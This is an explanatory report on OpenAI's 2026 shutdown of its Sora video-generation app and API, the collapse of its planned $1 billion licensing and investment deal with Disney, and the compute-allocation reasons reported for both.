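# OpenAI's closure of Sora and the end of its $1 billion Disney deal

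## What Sora was and how OpenAI closed it

Sora was a line of OpenAI models that generated video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI previewed the first model in February 2024 and opened it to ChatGPT subscribers that December. On 30 September 2025, it released Sora 2 and a social video app, also called Sora. On 24 March 2026, less than six months later, OpenAI said it would close the app and its other products that used the video models. Its three-month-old licensing and investment agreement with Disney, worth $1 billion to OpenAI, also ended.

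The one name covers the models, the app and a website, and several mistakes about the closure come from mixing them up.

### From research preview to Sora 2

OpenAI introduced the first version of Sora as a demonstration. *Sora*, the web page that accompanied the preview, described clips up to a minute long. OpenAI gave access only to red teamers, who test a system for harmful uses, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers whose feedback it wanted.

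OpenAI described Sora's method in a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). One network compresses each training video, in space and in time, into a smaller numerical form, which is then cut into patches. Each patch covers a small part of the picture over a short stretch of time. During training, the model receives a caption and patches with random noise mixed in, and learns to predict the clean patches. To make a clip, it starts from patches of pure noise and removes the noise, guided by the user's prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Because most people type short prompts, a language model first expands the prompt into a detailed description of the scene.

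Four terms recur in accounts of why Sora closed. A training run is the long computation in which a new model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, in this case to make a clip. Both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which a company has to divide among research, training and serving its users. An API is the paid interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

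OpenAI wanted more from Sora than film clips, and argued in the technical report that ever larger video models were a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. It acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. The first Sora could often keep track of a person who had left the frame, and could show a man biting a burger and leaving bite marks, but it got the physics of shattering glass wrong. Researchers call a model that predicts how a physical scene changes, including in response to actions, a world model. OpenAI's own phrase is "world simulation", which it had used for two years before repeating it in the closing statement.

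OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, in a faster version called Sora Turbo with its own website. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) set out the terms. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 clips a month at 480p, a low resolution, or fewer at 720p. The more expensive Pro plan offered ten times the usage, higher resolutions and longer clips. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, a third of the length shown in the preview. OpenAI did not offer Sora in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and barred anyone under 18 from using it. It also acknowledged that the model often produced unrealistic physics and said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone.

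Sora 2 followed nine months later. It added speech and sound effects synchronized with the picture, and OpenAI claimed in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it also modeled physics better. When a basketball player missed a shot, earlier models tended to move the ball into the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI thought Sora 2 might be the "GPT‑3.5 moment for video", a reference to the language model on which it had launched ChatGPT in 2022.

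### The Sora app

The app launched on the iPhone in the United States and Canada, by invitation only. Each new user received four codes to pass on to friends, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features* reported. An Android version followed in November 2025.

The app opened on a vertical feed of short clips, like TikTok's, but a model had generated every clip. Users could type a prompt to make a new clip, usually about ten seconds long, or remix someone else's, keeping its idea and changing what happened in it. OpenAI said it had not tuned the feed to maximise the time people spent on it. By default, the feed favoured people the user followed and clips likely to inspire the user to make their own, and users could redirect it with instructions in ordinary language. Teenagers could see only a limited number of clips a day.

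OpenAI built the app around one feature, the cameo, which Axios put in the headline of *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). To make a cameo, a user recorded one short video with sound. The app used the recording to verify the user's identity and capture their face and voice, and Sora 2 could then put them into any scene. Users decided who else could use their cameo, could withdraw permission, and could see every clip that contained it, including other people's drafts. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", and the launch post on its website now uses the new word throughout.

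The app was free at first, with limits that OpenAI called generous but subject to available compute. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, by the end free users could make about five 10-second clips a day. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make a limited number of 15-second clips at 720p. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use Sora 2 Pro, a slower but better model, and make clips of up to 25 seconds at 1080p.

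It is less clear how OpenAI meant to earn money from free users. AP (2026) described the app as a bid for attention and potentially for the advertising that follows short video. But at launch, OpenAI said its only current plan was to let users pay for an extra clip when demand exceeded computing capacity. So OpenAI expected from launch that a shortage of chips would limit the app's growth, and it had no advertising business ready to pay for more chips.

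Developers could also use Sora through an API. A company's software could submit a prompt and download the clip once it had rendered, which sometimes took several minutes. It could request clips of up to 20 seconds and extend them in stages to two minutes. The rules were much tighter than in the app. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, ruled out real people, copyrighted characters and copyrighted music. A "character" in the API was a reusable animal, mascot or object. OpenAI blocked human likenesses there by default, although a friend's face was the main attraction of the app.

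### The announcement of 24 March 2026

OpenAI announced the closure on a Tuesday afternoon in a post on X. It thanked the people who had used Sora, acknowledged that the news was "disappointing", and promised to give dates for the app and the API later, but it gave no reason. Schoon noted in *OpenAI shutting down Sora video generation app, but without explaining why* that OpenAI first said goodbye to "Sora" and then changed the words to "the Sora app". Schoon took the change to mean that video generation would presumably remain available elsewhere, which was a fair reading of the post but wrong.

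A spokesperson's statement the same day went further. OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora "in the consumer app and API", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The next sentence of the statement began "As we focus and compute demand grows" and said the Sora research team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". The clause about compute introduces the team's future research, so readers had to infer any link to the closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) came closer to giving a motive, reporting that the company wanted to narrow its focus and its use of people and computers.

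Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was plainer with employees. He told them in a note that the company would wind down the products that used its video models, according to a report by the Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. The consumer app and the developer version would both close, and ChatGPT would not have video either. The Journal described the decision as one of several steps to refocus on business and coding before a possible stock market flotation, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). Altman also told staff that ending Sora would free resources for the next generation of models, according to a report by The Information cited in MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Though reported secondhand, that remark is the closest thing on record to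 a reason from Altman himself.

Altman dropped a plan to add video generation to ChatGPT, not an existing feature. The Verge reported that OpenAI was reversing its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would "no longer" support video, which implied that it already did.

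The decision looked sudden from outside. OpenAI withdrew the first-generation Sora in the United States on 13 March, and its community forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, told users there that Sora 2 would be the only video generation tool from then on. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The Verge noted that the company had published a post on using Sora safely just the day before. These notices suggest that much of the organisation still expected Sora 2 to continue, but they are weak evidence of when its leaders decided to close it, because a large company may prepare such notices weeks ahead.

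### The two closing dates

OpenAI closed Sora in two stages. It shut down the app and website on 26 April 2026, then withdrew the API and the Sora 2 models on 24 September.

The gap between the dates probably reflects OpenAI's usual notice period more than any second thoughts. In *Deprecations*, its running list of products due for withdrawal, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It told developers on 24 March, the day of the public announcement, and gave them exactly six months. The list also has a column for recommended replacements. When OpenAI retired its older image models, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, it named newer ones there, but the column is blank for every Sora model. OpenAI confirms in its developer guide that no one-to-one replacement exists. No Sora 3 therefore replaced Sora 2, although The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive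 Sora* later raised the prospect of a return.

The Sora app was just under six months old when OpenAI announced its closure, and it worked for about another month. The API closed five months after the app. The fifteen months sometimes given as the app's lifespan are counted from the release of the first Sora model on the web, in December 2024, to the announcement.

Users had about a month to download their videos and images from the Sora library. OpenAI urged them to do so before the cutoff and said it had not decided whether to offer a final export window afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, updated after the app closed, still offered an export tool that emails users when their files are ready. OpenAI will permanently delete the data once any final window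 passes. Customers could use unspent credits in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had to request refunds through the ordinary procedure for ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Four explanations

OpenAI said little about its reasons, so others have suggested their own. The explanation closest to Altman's own remark is that Sora was using scarce chips that OpenAI could put to better use on other models and products. Another is that too few people wanted a feed of AI video. Engadget noted that new installs and spending in the app had been falling month after month by the start of 2026. Others point to the disputes over copyright and people's likenesses. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) observed that the closure removed this category of risk before an IPO. Some in the industry told The Verge that Sora had fallen behind competing video models. If so, OpenAI was paying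 heavily for a product that was no longer the best.

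## The Disney agreement and how it ended

Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI on 11 December 2025, ten weeks after the Sora app launched. Disney was the first major company to license its characters for Sora, and it also agreed to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares. The two companies never completed the deal. Disney decided against investing only after OpenAI had decided to close Sora. Some press reports attributed the deal's end to Disney's withdrawal, and others to OpenAI's closure of Sora.

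### The terms

Disney published the main terms in a press release. For three years, people would be able to make short Sora videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. The licence also covered ChatGPT Images, OpenAI's image generator. Disney expected both tools to start generating its characters in early 2026.

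The licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters" but excluded "any talent likenesses or voices". Users could have asked for Simba, or for Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor. Han Solo and Princess Leia were included only in animated or illustrated versions, so the licence would not have allowed a clip showing a young Harrison Ford. Disney's ownership of these characters does not automatically include the right to reproduce an actor's face or voice.

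The agreement had four parts, and each company would have given something in every one of them.

| Part of the agreement | What Disney would give | What OpenAI would give | Did it need Sora? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character licence | Use of its characters | Warrants to buy OpenAI shares | Partly, since it also covered still images |
| Clips on Disney+ | A place on its streaming service | Selected videos that fans had made | Yes |
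| Software | Payment as a major customer | API access, and ChatGPT for Disney's staff | Mostly not |
| Investment | $1 billion | Shares | No |

Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told analysts on 2 February 2026 that the agreement covered about 250 characters and 30-second videos (*Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). That was slightly longer than the 25 seconds the Sora app offered its Pro subscribers. Disney also hoped to let Disney+ subscribers make Sora videos within Disney+.

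Accounts differ on whether the licence was exclusive, though the deal ended too early for the difference to matter. DeepLearning.AI's *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described a three-year exclusive agreement, while Parameter reported that Disney could license its characters to other AI companies after one year. Disney's release did not mention exclusivity.

### Who was to pay whom

Disney was to pay $1 billion for shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI was to pay Disney separately to use its characters. Calling the agreement a "$1 billion licensing deal" is therefore misleading, because the $1 billion was not a licence fee.

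Five days after the announcement, Ghaffary and Buckley reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock* that OpenAI would pay Disney only in warrants, not cash, citing unnamed sources. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose Disney had received warrants for $100 million of shares at the December price. If OpenAI's share price then doubled, Disney could pay $100 million for shares worth $200 million. If the price fell and stayed down, the warrants would expire worthless. The companies did not disclose how many warrants Disney would receive or the price at which it could buy the shares.

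Disney was giving up immediate income for a possible larger gain. Ghaffary and Buckley's sources said the arrangement would align the two companies' interests if Sora succeeded, but the alignment was loose because the value of Disney's warrants and shares would have depended on OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, and a video app was a small part of that. If OpenAI could earn more by using Sora's chips for something else, closing Sora would have made Disney's warrants and shares more valuable. At that valuation, $1 billion would have bought about 0.2% of the company, too little to give Disney much say over which products OpenAI kept.

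DeepLearning.AI's *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* gave a different account of the payment, reporting that OpenAI would compensate Disney for uses of its characters at an undisclosed rate, which sounds like a royalty. Iger's remark to analysts that this was an agreement "that we are getting paid for" could support either version, because warrants are also a form of payment. Bloomberg's account is probably right, because it is more specific and cites people familiar with the terms. Bloomberg repeated it on the day of the closure, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Both companies declined to comment on it, and neither has published a contract. DeepLearning.AI also wrote incorrectly that Disney "bought" its stake in OpenAI. The purchase never took place.

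### Why Disney agreed, and who objected

Iger's main commercial reason for the deal was Disney+. Disney had watched short and user-made videos grow on YouTube and wanted some of its own. Iger told analysts on Disney's February call that the deal "jumpstarts our ability to have short-form video on Disney+". Fans would make the clips, and Disney would choose which ones to show. When an analyst asked whether a flood of AI clips might reduce demand for Disney's films and series, Iger said he did not expect any effect.

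Disney also wanted to show that an AI company could get permission to use its characters by asking. The day before the announcement, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing the company of "infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale". *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported the letter and said Disney saw the OpenAI deal as proof that licensing its characters for AI could be a business.

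The letter and the licence supported each other. A licence is worth little if other companies can use the same characters for free, so Disney had to object to unlicensed use. A licence can also help in court, because American judges consider harm to the owner's market when deciding whether a use of copyrighted work is fair. But the agreement was a weak precedent even before it collapsed, because it set no cash price for the characters and Disney was going to invest far more in OpenAI than it would initially receive.

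The deal appealed to OpenAI for more than Disney's characters. OpenAI had spent months talking to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. about Sora, according to Ghaffary and Buckley, and was competing with Google and the video company Runway. Disney's investment would have been the largest by a major studio in a developer of AI models. Iger also lent Disney's reputation to a technology that many people in Hollywood feared.

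The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, objected most to that endorsement. It accused OpenAI of training its models on guild members' work without permission, and said that Disney's deal appeared to sanction the theft. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was more guarded. It said that both companies had assured it that they would respect performers' rights, and that it would monitor how they carried out the agreement. *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*, an article in the animation trade publication Cartoon Brew, described the wider worry among guilds and artists, who did not know how the licensed characters might circulate in AI-generated videos or what material OpenAI had used for training.

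The terms help to explain why writers and actors reacted differently. Disney addressed the actors' most obvious concern by excluding faces and voices. It had nothing similar to offer the writers and animators who created the characters, because they had generally worked as employees and Disney owned the results. They objected to training as much as to output, and a licence for future videos did not resolve that complaint.

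### An agreement that never closed

About halfway through the press release, Disney said the transaction was still "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements", corporate and board approvals, and the usual closing conditions, although the release read like the announcement of a finished deal. The companies had settled the outline, but their lawyers still had to write the binding contracts, and money and shares would change hands only at closing. In the small print, Disney listed a failure to reach definitive agreements among the risks.

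Iger's remarks on a call in February make it harder to tell whether the licence was in force. He said "we are getting paid", which suggests that it already was, perhaps because the companies had signed it before the investment. But he also described Sora videos on Disney+ as a plan.

Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the deal had never closed and that no money had changed hands, according to the Reuters story BusinessWorld carried as *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. Ars Technica's *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* cites a source who told Axios the same about the money, and two people who told the Financial Times that the deal had never got off the ground as OpenAI changed direction. The technology site 404 Media wrote in *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* that Disney never got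 as far as letting people build anything with its characters.

Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, looked for the licence agreement but found no record that anyone had filed it. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, he thought it likely that the companies had never agreed final terms for the investment. The missing document is only weak evidence for that, because listed American companies only have to file contracts that are material to their business, and $1 billion was about 4% of Disney's revenue in the first three months of 2026.

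A shareholder letter that Disney filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 6 May is firmer evidence. In it, Disney (2026) referred to "our previously planned investment in the company". So Disney had never bought a stake in OpenAI, and had no stake to sell or money to get back.

### The last weeks

Despite the unfinished paperwork, the two companies were working together until the day before the closure. Jin and Toonkel reported that in mid-March OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license Sora's tools to Hollywood studios. It had begun testing a version with extra safeguards for companies such as Disney. Selected Disney executives would have used it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, without giving OpenAI access to what they made. Disney expected to introduce the tool as early as that spring and was also discussing using ChatGPT across the company.

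This business version would have served a different purpose from the fan videos in the press release. A studio can test advertising ideas in private without a popular social app, so weak public interest in the app did not make the tool useless to Disney. Disney therefore had its own reason to be surprised when OpenAI closed everything at once.

OpenAI executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters. They also dropped their plan to offer video in ChatGPT, where Disney's characters might still have appeared. That decision had more to do with OpenAI's supply of chips than with Disney.

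Teams from OpenAI and Disney met on the evening of Monday 23 March to work on a project linked to Sora. Thirty minutes after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping the tool, according to the Reuters story in BusinessWorld. "It was a big rug-pull," a source said. OpenAI announced the decision on Tuesday afternoon.

Jin and Toonkel reported in The Wall Street Journal that many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI announced it, but by Reuters' account, Disney's team had known since the previous evening. The accounts could both be true if that team kept the news to itself overnight, though that would be odd for a decision that ended a $1 billion plan. Otherwise, one of the sources has the time wrong. Either way, Disney had less than a day's notice, as did some of OpenAI's own Sora staff, who heard only on Tuesday morning.

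Traube of Hughes Hubbard said OpenAI may not have owed Disney any warning. To explain why OpenAI gave none, Traube suggested that the negotiations might have soured, making OpenAI less willing to alert Disney, or that OpenAI might have deliberately slowed the investment paperwork once it expected to close Sora. Traube also noted that Disney did not take part in OpenAI's most recent funding round.

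Traube was speculating from outside the negotiations, and the known facts fit the second idea better. Two companies in an open quarrel would probably not have been running a trial and holding project meetings. A deliberate delay by OpenAI is more consistent with the Financial Times' report that the deal stalled while OpenAI changed direction, although no source has said the delay was deliberate. Disney still seems to have expected to invest, since its finance chief later told analysts that the company had set cash aside for the deal.

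### Whether Disney withdrew

The account that Disney withdrew comes largely from The Hollywood Reporter, whose source said that Disney was "also exiting the deal", as quoted in updown.ru's *Disney Pulls Out of $1 B. Deal with OpenAI's Video Platform Sora* (2026). The word "also" puts Disney's exit alongside OpenAI's decision to close Sora, but headlines tended to omit it. The music and culture site Consequence titled its article *Sora Shuts Down as Disney Backs Out of $1 Billion Investment*, although the text called Disney's withdrawal an "immediate consequence of the Sora shutdown".

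404 Media went further, writing that Disney had pulled the plug on "the whole endeavor" and arguing that the failure showed AI would not transform Hollywood. Sora's weak public reception gives that argument some support, but Disney's conduct gives it very little. Disney was preparing to use Sora in its own work when OpenAI closed it, so the end of the deal does not mean that Disney rejected the product.

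Disney has consistently said in public that the deal ended because of OpenAI's decision. On the day of the closure, a spokesperson said that Disney respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". Six weeks later, Disney told shareholders that OpenAI had "opted to shut down Sora, and as a result we will not proceed" with the investment. Disney had an interest in giving this account, since it had promoted the deal heavily and would not have wanted to look fickle. But it made the statement to shareholders in a securities filing, where misleading investors carries legal risk, and the order of events matches what Reuters and the Wall Street Journal learned from their own sources. OpenAI said more neutrally that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law, and did not suggest that Disney had moved first.

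Even so, parts of the agreement could have survived Sora's closure. OpenAI kept its image generator, which the licence also covered, and Disney could still have bought OpenAI's software and shares. Nothing in the announced terms made the investment depend on Sora. Disney decided that it did not want the shares without Sora, and it was free to withdraw because the deal had never closed.

Disney has not explained this choice beyond the words "as a result", but the shares probably made more sense to it as part of a package that also included warrants, videos for Disney+ and early use of a new production tool. Without the package, Disney would have been a very small shareholder in a company that had just dropped their main joint project at a few hours' notice. It is fair to say that Disney withdrew its investment, but it did so after OpenAI had closed Sora.

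One person told Reuters that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together or invest in one another. Four days later, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant". Both reports can be true, because companies can keep talking without having a project. In May, Disney told shareholders that it would not make the investment but was still exploring "potential commercial opportunities with OpenAI and others", so it could still become a customer.

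By August, Disney was putting the money toward buying back its own shares. Hugh Johnston, its chief financial officer, said in Disney's *Q3 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company had raised its planned share repurchases for the year from about $7 billion to at least $9 billion. The extra money came largely from the cash it had reserved for OpenAI and from the expected proceeds of a separate transaction involving A&E, the television company. The target had already reached $8 billion in the May letter that called off the investment, so the first increase matched the sum meant for OpenAI.

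### Disney's later agreements

Disney continued to pursue AI under Josh D'Amaro, who succeeded Iger in March, the month OpenAI closed Sora. By the end of that month, Disney was in talks with more than a dozen partners about other AI tools, a person familiar with the situation told Jin and Toonkel. Talks with so many partners suggest Disney did not want to depend on one supplier again, although a company of its size would probably have been talking to several anyway.

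D'Amaro has mostly described uses of AI within the company to investors. In Disney's *Q2 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in May, he spoke of using it to make production more efficient, recommend programmes on Disney+ and ESPN, target advertisements and help families plan trips to the parks. The studio examples on the August call were more specific: converting more films to 3D, adding visual effects to shots where they would once have been too expensive, and speeding up rendering, the process that turns a digital scene into finished images. D'Amaro said on both calls that human creativity would stay at the centre. None of these examples would let the public generate videos of Disney characters, which was the main novelty of the Sora licence.

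Disney also remained interested in short videos. In March 2026, the same month that OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it began rolling out Verts, a vertical feed in the Disney+ mobile app. Iger had expected Sora to help fill the service with short clips. Disney had to launch the feed without them, but D'Amaro told analysts in May that the feed was already increasing engagement. Disney had also put videos by online creators about *Predator* and *Lilo & Stitch* on its streaming platforms. This suggests that Sora was a convenient but unnecessary source of short videos for Disney+.

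On 5 August 2026, Disney announced an agreement with TikTok that gave it another source of fan-made videos. TikTok will offer its creators material from hundreds of Disney films and series, according to Disney's *New Collaboration Puts Fan Creativity Front and Center*. Creators can opt in to have their videos appear on Verts as well as TikTok, and Disney will carry a curated selection, as it had planned to do with Sora clips. The companies will start with a US trial and intend to expand to other countries. They will also run a joint programme that offers selected creators rewards, more exposure and access to events.

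D'Amaro argued for the deal much as Iger had argued for Sora. He said fans were already making videos about Disney's stories elsewhere, and bringing the best of them to Disney+ would keep subscribers in the app longer. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, noted that the agreement followed the collapse of the OpenAI deal. Disney has not called the new agreement a replacement, though it serves some of the same purposes.

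With Sora, a user would have typed a description and the model would have generated a new scene, without any actor's face or voice. TikTok's creators will instead start from existing Disney material, including, according to the announcement, "memorable scenes and moments from Disney movies and shows". If these include live-action footage, actors will appear in the videos, which Disney had ruled out with Sora. But the footage will show performances they actually gave, so a union would have less reason to fear that AI was generating new ones.

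The financial terms also appear simpler than those of the OpenAI deal, from what the companies have disclosed. Disney announced no investment in TikTok and no warrants, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, noted that the companies had disclosed no advertising terms. If TikTok ended the programme, Disney would lose a supply of videos, but it would not have $1 billion invested in TikTok.

Disney and TikTok did not mention AI generation in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the agreement allows fans to use it. A creator might edit together scenes from *Toy Story* by hand, or might give the same material to a video model and ask for a scene that Pixar never made. The rules for creators will have to specify whether the second kind of video can appear on Disney+.

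## The view that the chips were worth more elsewhere

OpenAI says that it closed Sora because it had too few chips for everything it wanted to do, and other products were a better use of them. Altman gave this reason in his first interview about the closure, on a podcast that iHeartMedia (2026) released on 2 April. "It's always about compute," he said, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. A spokeswoman had already told Jin and Toonkel of the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI uses its computing power where it produces the most economic value in the long run.

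This is a claim about Sora's value relative to other products, so it could be true even if Sora had been popular and profitable.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a resource is what it would have earned in its best alternative use. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that cost $50,000 a day to run. If they generate video, they bring in $60,000 a day, a profit of $10,000. If they run a coding tool, they bring in $90,000, a profit of $40,000. Keeping the video product leaves the company $30,000 a day worse off than switching to the coding tool, even though video is profitable.

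The argument works only if the supply of chips is fixed. If the company could rent another 1,000 chips at the same price, it would run both products and earn $50,000. In March 2026, OpenAI could not easily get more chips. Axios reported that every leading AI company was short of processing power for both research and products. OpenAI had just announced $110 billion of new investment, but data centres take time to build and fill with chips.

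The shortage had already reached Sora's users in late 2025, when OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run AI models, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. Each new Sora user took capacity from something else at OpenAI, whereas most apps benefit from a rush of new users. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, concluded that having a crowd of users can be as dangerous for a startup as lacking them.

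Altman has described OpenAI's business in similar terms. "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin," he said on another podcast, quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. He added that any positive margin would let the business grow, because demand was unlimited. That is true only while OpenAI can get more chips. When it cannot, products with larger margins displace those with smaller ones.

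Sora was losing money, according to the Journal's source, so OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to close it. But even if Sora had covered its costs, perhaps by charging more, it would have had to earn as much from each chip as OpenAI's best alternative to justify keeping them.

### What OpenAI wanted the chips for

The best alternative use for the chips was software for programmers and businesses, where OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had won over many software engineers, and Claude Cowork offered similar help with office work. Anthropic had stayed out of image, audio and video generation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) noted. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained ground, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales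 Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting in March that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call". "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. Reuters reported on 16 March that Altman and the head of research, Mark Chen, were reviewing which areas to cut back, and that staff would hear the results within weeks (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*). OpenAI announced Sora's closure eight days later.

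Simo also wrote a memo on the plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's Atlas browser in one desktop "superapp", arguing that spreading the company across too many apps had slowed it down. The superapp would rely on agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps on the user's computer. Codex's product lead told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, that OpenAI eventually wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users. An agent can work for minutes or hours on a single request, so the plan would need many chips. OpenAI later confirmed that it was combining the apps and began to introduce the new one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*.

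The most urgent demand for chips came from a new language model code-named Spud. Heath (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that by the day of the closure, OpenAI had finished Spud's pretraining, the longest stage of its training, and Altman expected to have a "very strong model" within a few weeks. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI needed to free capacity for the coding and business products that would run on Spud.

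OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips among teams. Jin and Toonkel reported that some were surprised at how many Sora received, because video tools earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. Heath wrote that every chip used to make Sora clips was unavailable for Codex or OpenAI's business products.

Neither investigation reported what share of OpenAI's chips Sora used, and OpenAI has not published the figure. Outsiders can tell that Sora used enough chips to annoy other teams, but they cannot calculate how much Codex gained from Sora's closure.

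### From a smaller Sora to none

OpenAI's leaders did not set out to abandon video. In early February, seven weeks before the closure, Simo said on the podcast ACCESS that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT. The praise is weak evidence of what she thought, since executives usually praise their own products in public, but the hint is better evidence because it matched the company's plans.

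In mid-March, OpenAI still intended to move video generation into ChatGPT, according to a Journal report that The Decoder summarised on 17 March. The research team was about to start training a new video model for that purpose. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI calculated what the training run would cost, cancelled it, gave up on selling video through ChatGPT and decided to drop Sora altogether. They did not say when OpenAI made these decisions, but if the mid-March report was current, OpenAI abandoned the ChatGPT plan about a week later.

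The cancelled training run helps to explain why OpenAI closed Sora completely instead of shrinking it, the normal response to a chip shortage. OpenAI could have kept a smaller Sora by ending free use, raising prices, serving only film studios, or moving video into ChatGPT, and this would have freed some chips. But to stay competitive in video generation, it would have had to keep training new models, and a training run takes the same number of chips however few customers use the result. The chips needed to train the next model may therefore have mattered more to the final decision than those needed to make clips for existing users.

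TechFinitive noted that the Sora team had announced new editing tools only the week before the closure. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), a Verge article with the same title as Heath's, reports that the safety guide published the day before the closure promised stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers. Altman told *Mostly Human* that he had warned both Iger and D'Amaro in advance. If so, Disney's two most senior executives may have known before the project team that heard on the Monday evening.

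Altman explained the change of course by saying that three or six months earlier, he had not expected the next models and the agents built on them to become so important so soon. He compared the decision to one OpenAI made around the time of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, when it stopped several projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate its chips and researchers on language models. His account would explain why OpenAI announced a three-year agreement with Disney in December and then abandoned it in March. It also fits the late timing better than a slow loss of users does, because Sora's use had already stalled by the end of 2025.

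### What happened to Spud, Codex and business sales

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, three days before it shut down the Sora app. Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got it first, and developers got API access a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), the company reported the largest improvements in coding, operating a computer, office work and early scientific research. The model arrived when Altman had said it would and served the products that insiders had named.

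The timing of GPT-5.5's release also partly supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI kept the Sora API open for its usual notice period, so it did not get all of Sora's chips back in time for the release. This suggests that either the API used few chips or the shortage was not severe enough to justify OpenAI breaking its own rules.

Codex was already growing quickly when OpenAI made its choice. It had 2 million weekly users in mid-March, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI pivots to enterprise and coding, declares war on 'side quests'* (2026). That figure may be unreliable, because the same page wrongly listed the Atlas browser among the products OpenAI was closing.

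Business sales took longer to improve, but by the autumn they were rising fast. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the business side had doubled in the quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026). Business customers now provided more than half of all revenue, which OpenAI had not expected until the end of the year (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026). Anthropic was still ahead, with about $17 billion in the same quarter, although the two companies have counted revenue differently.

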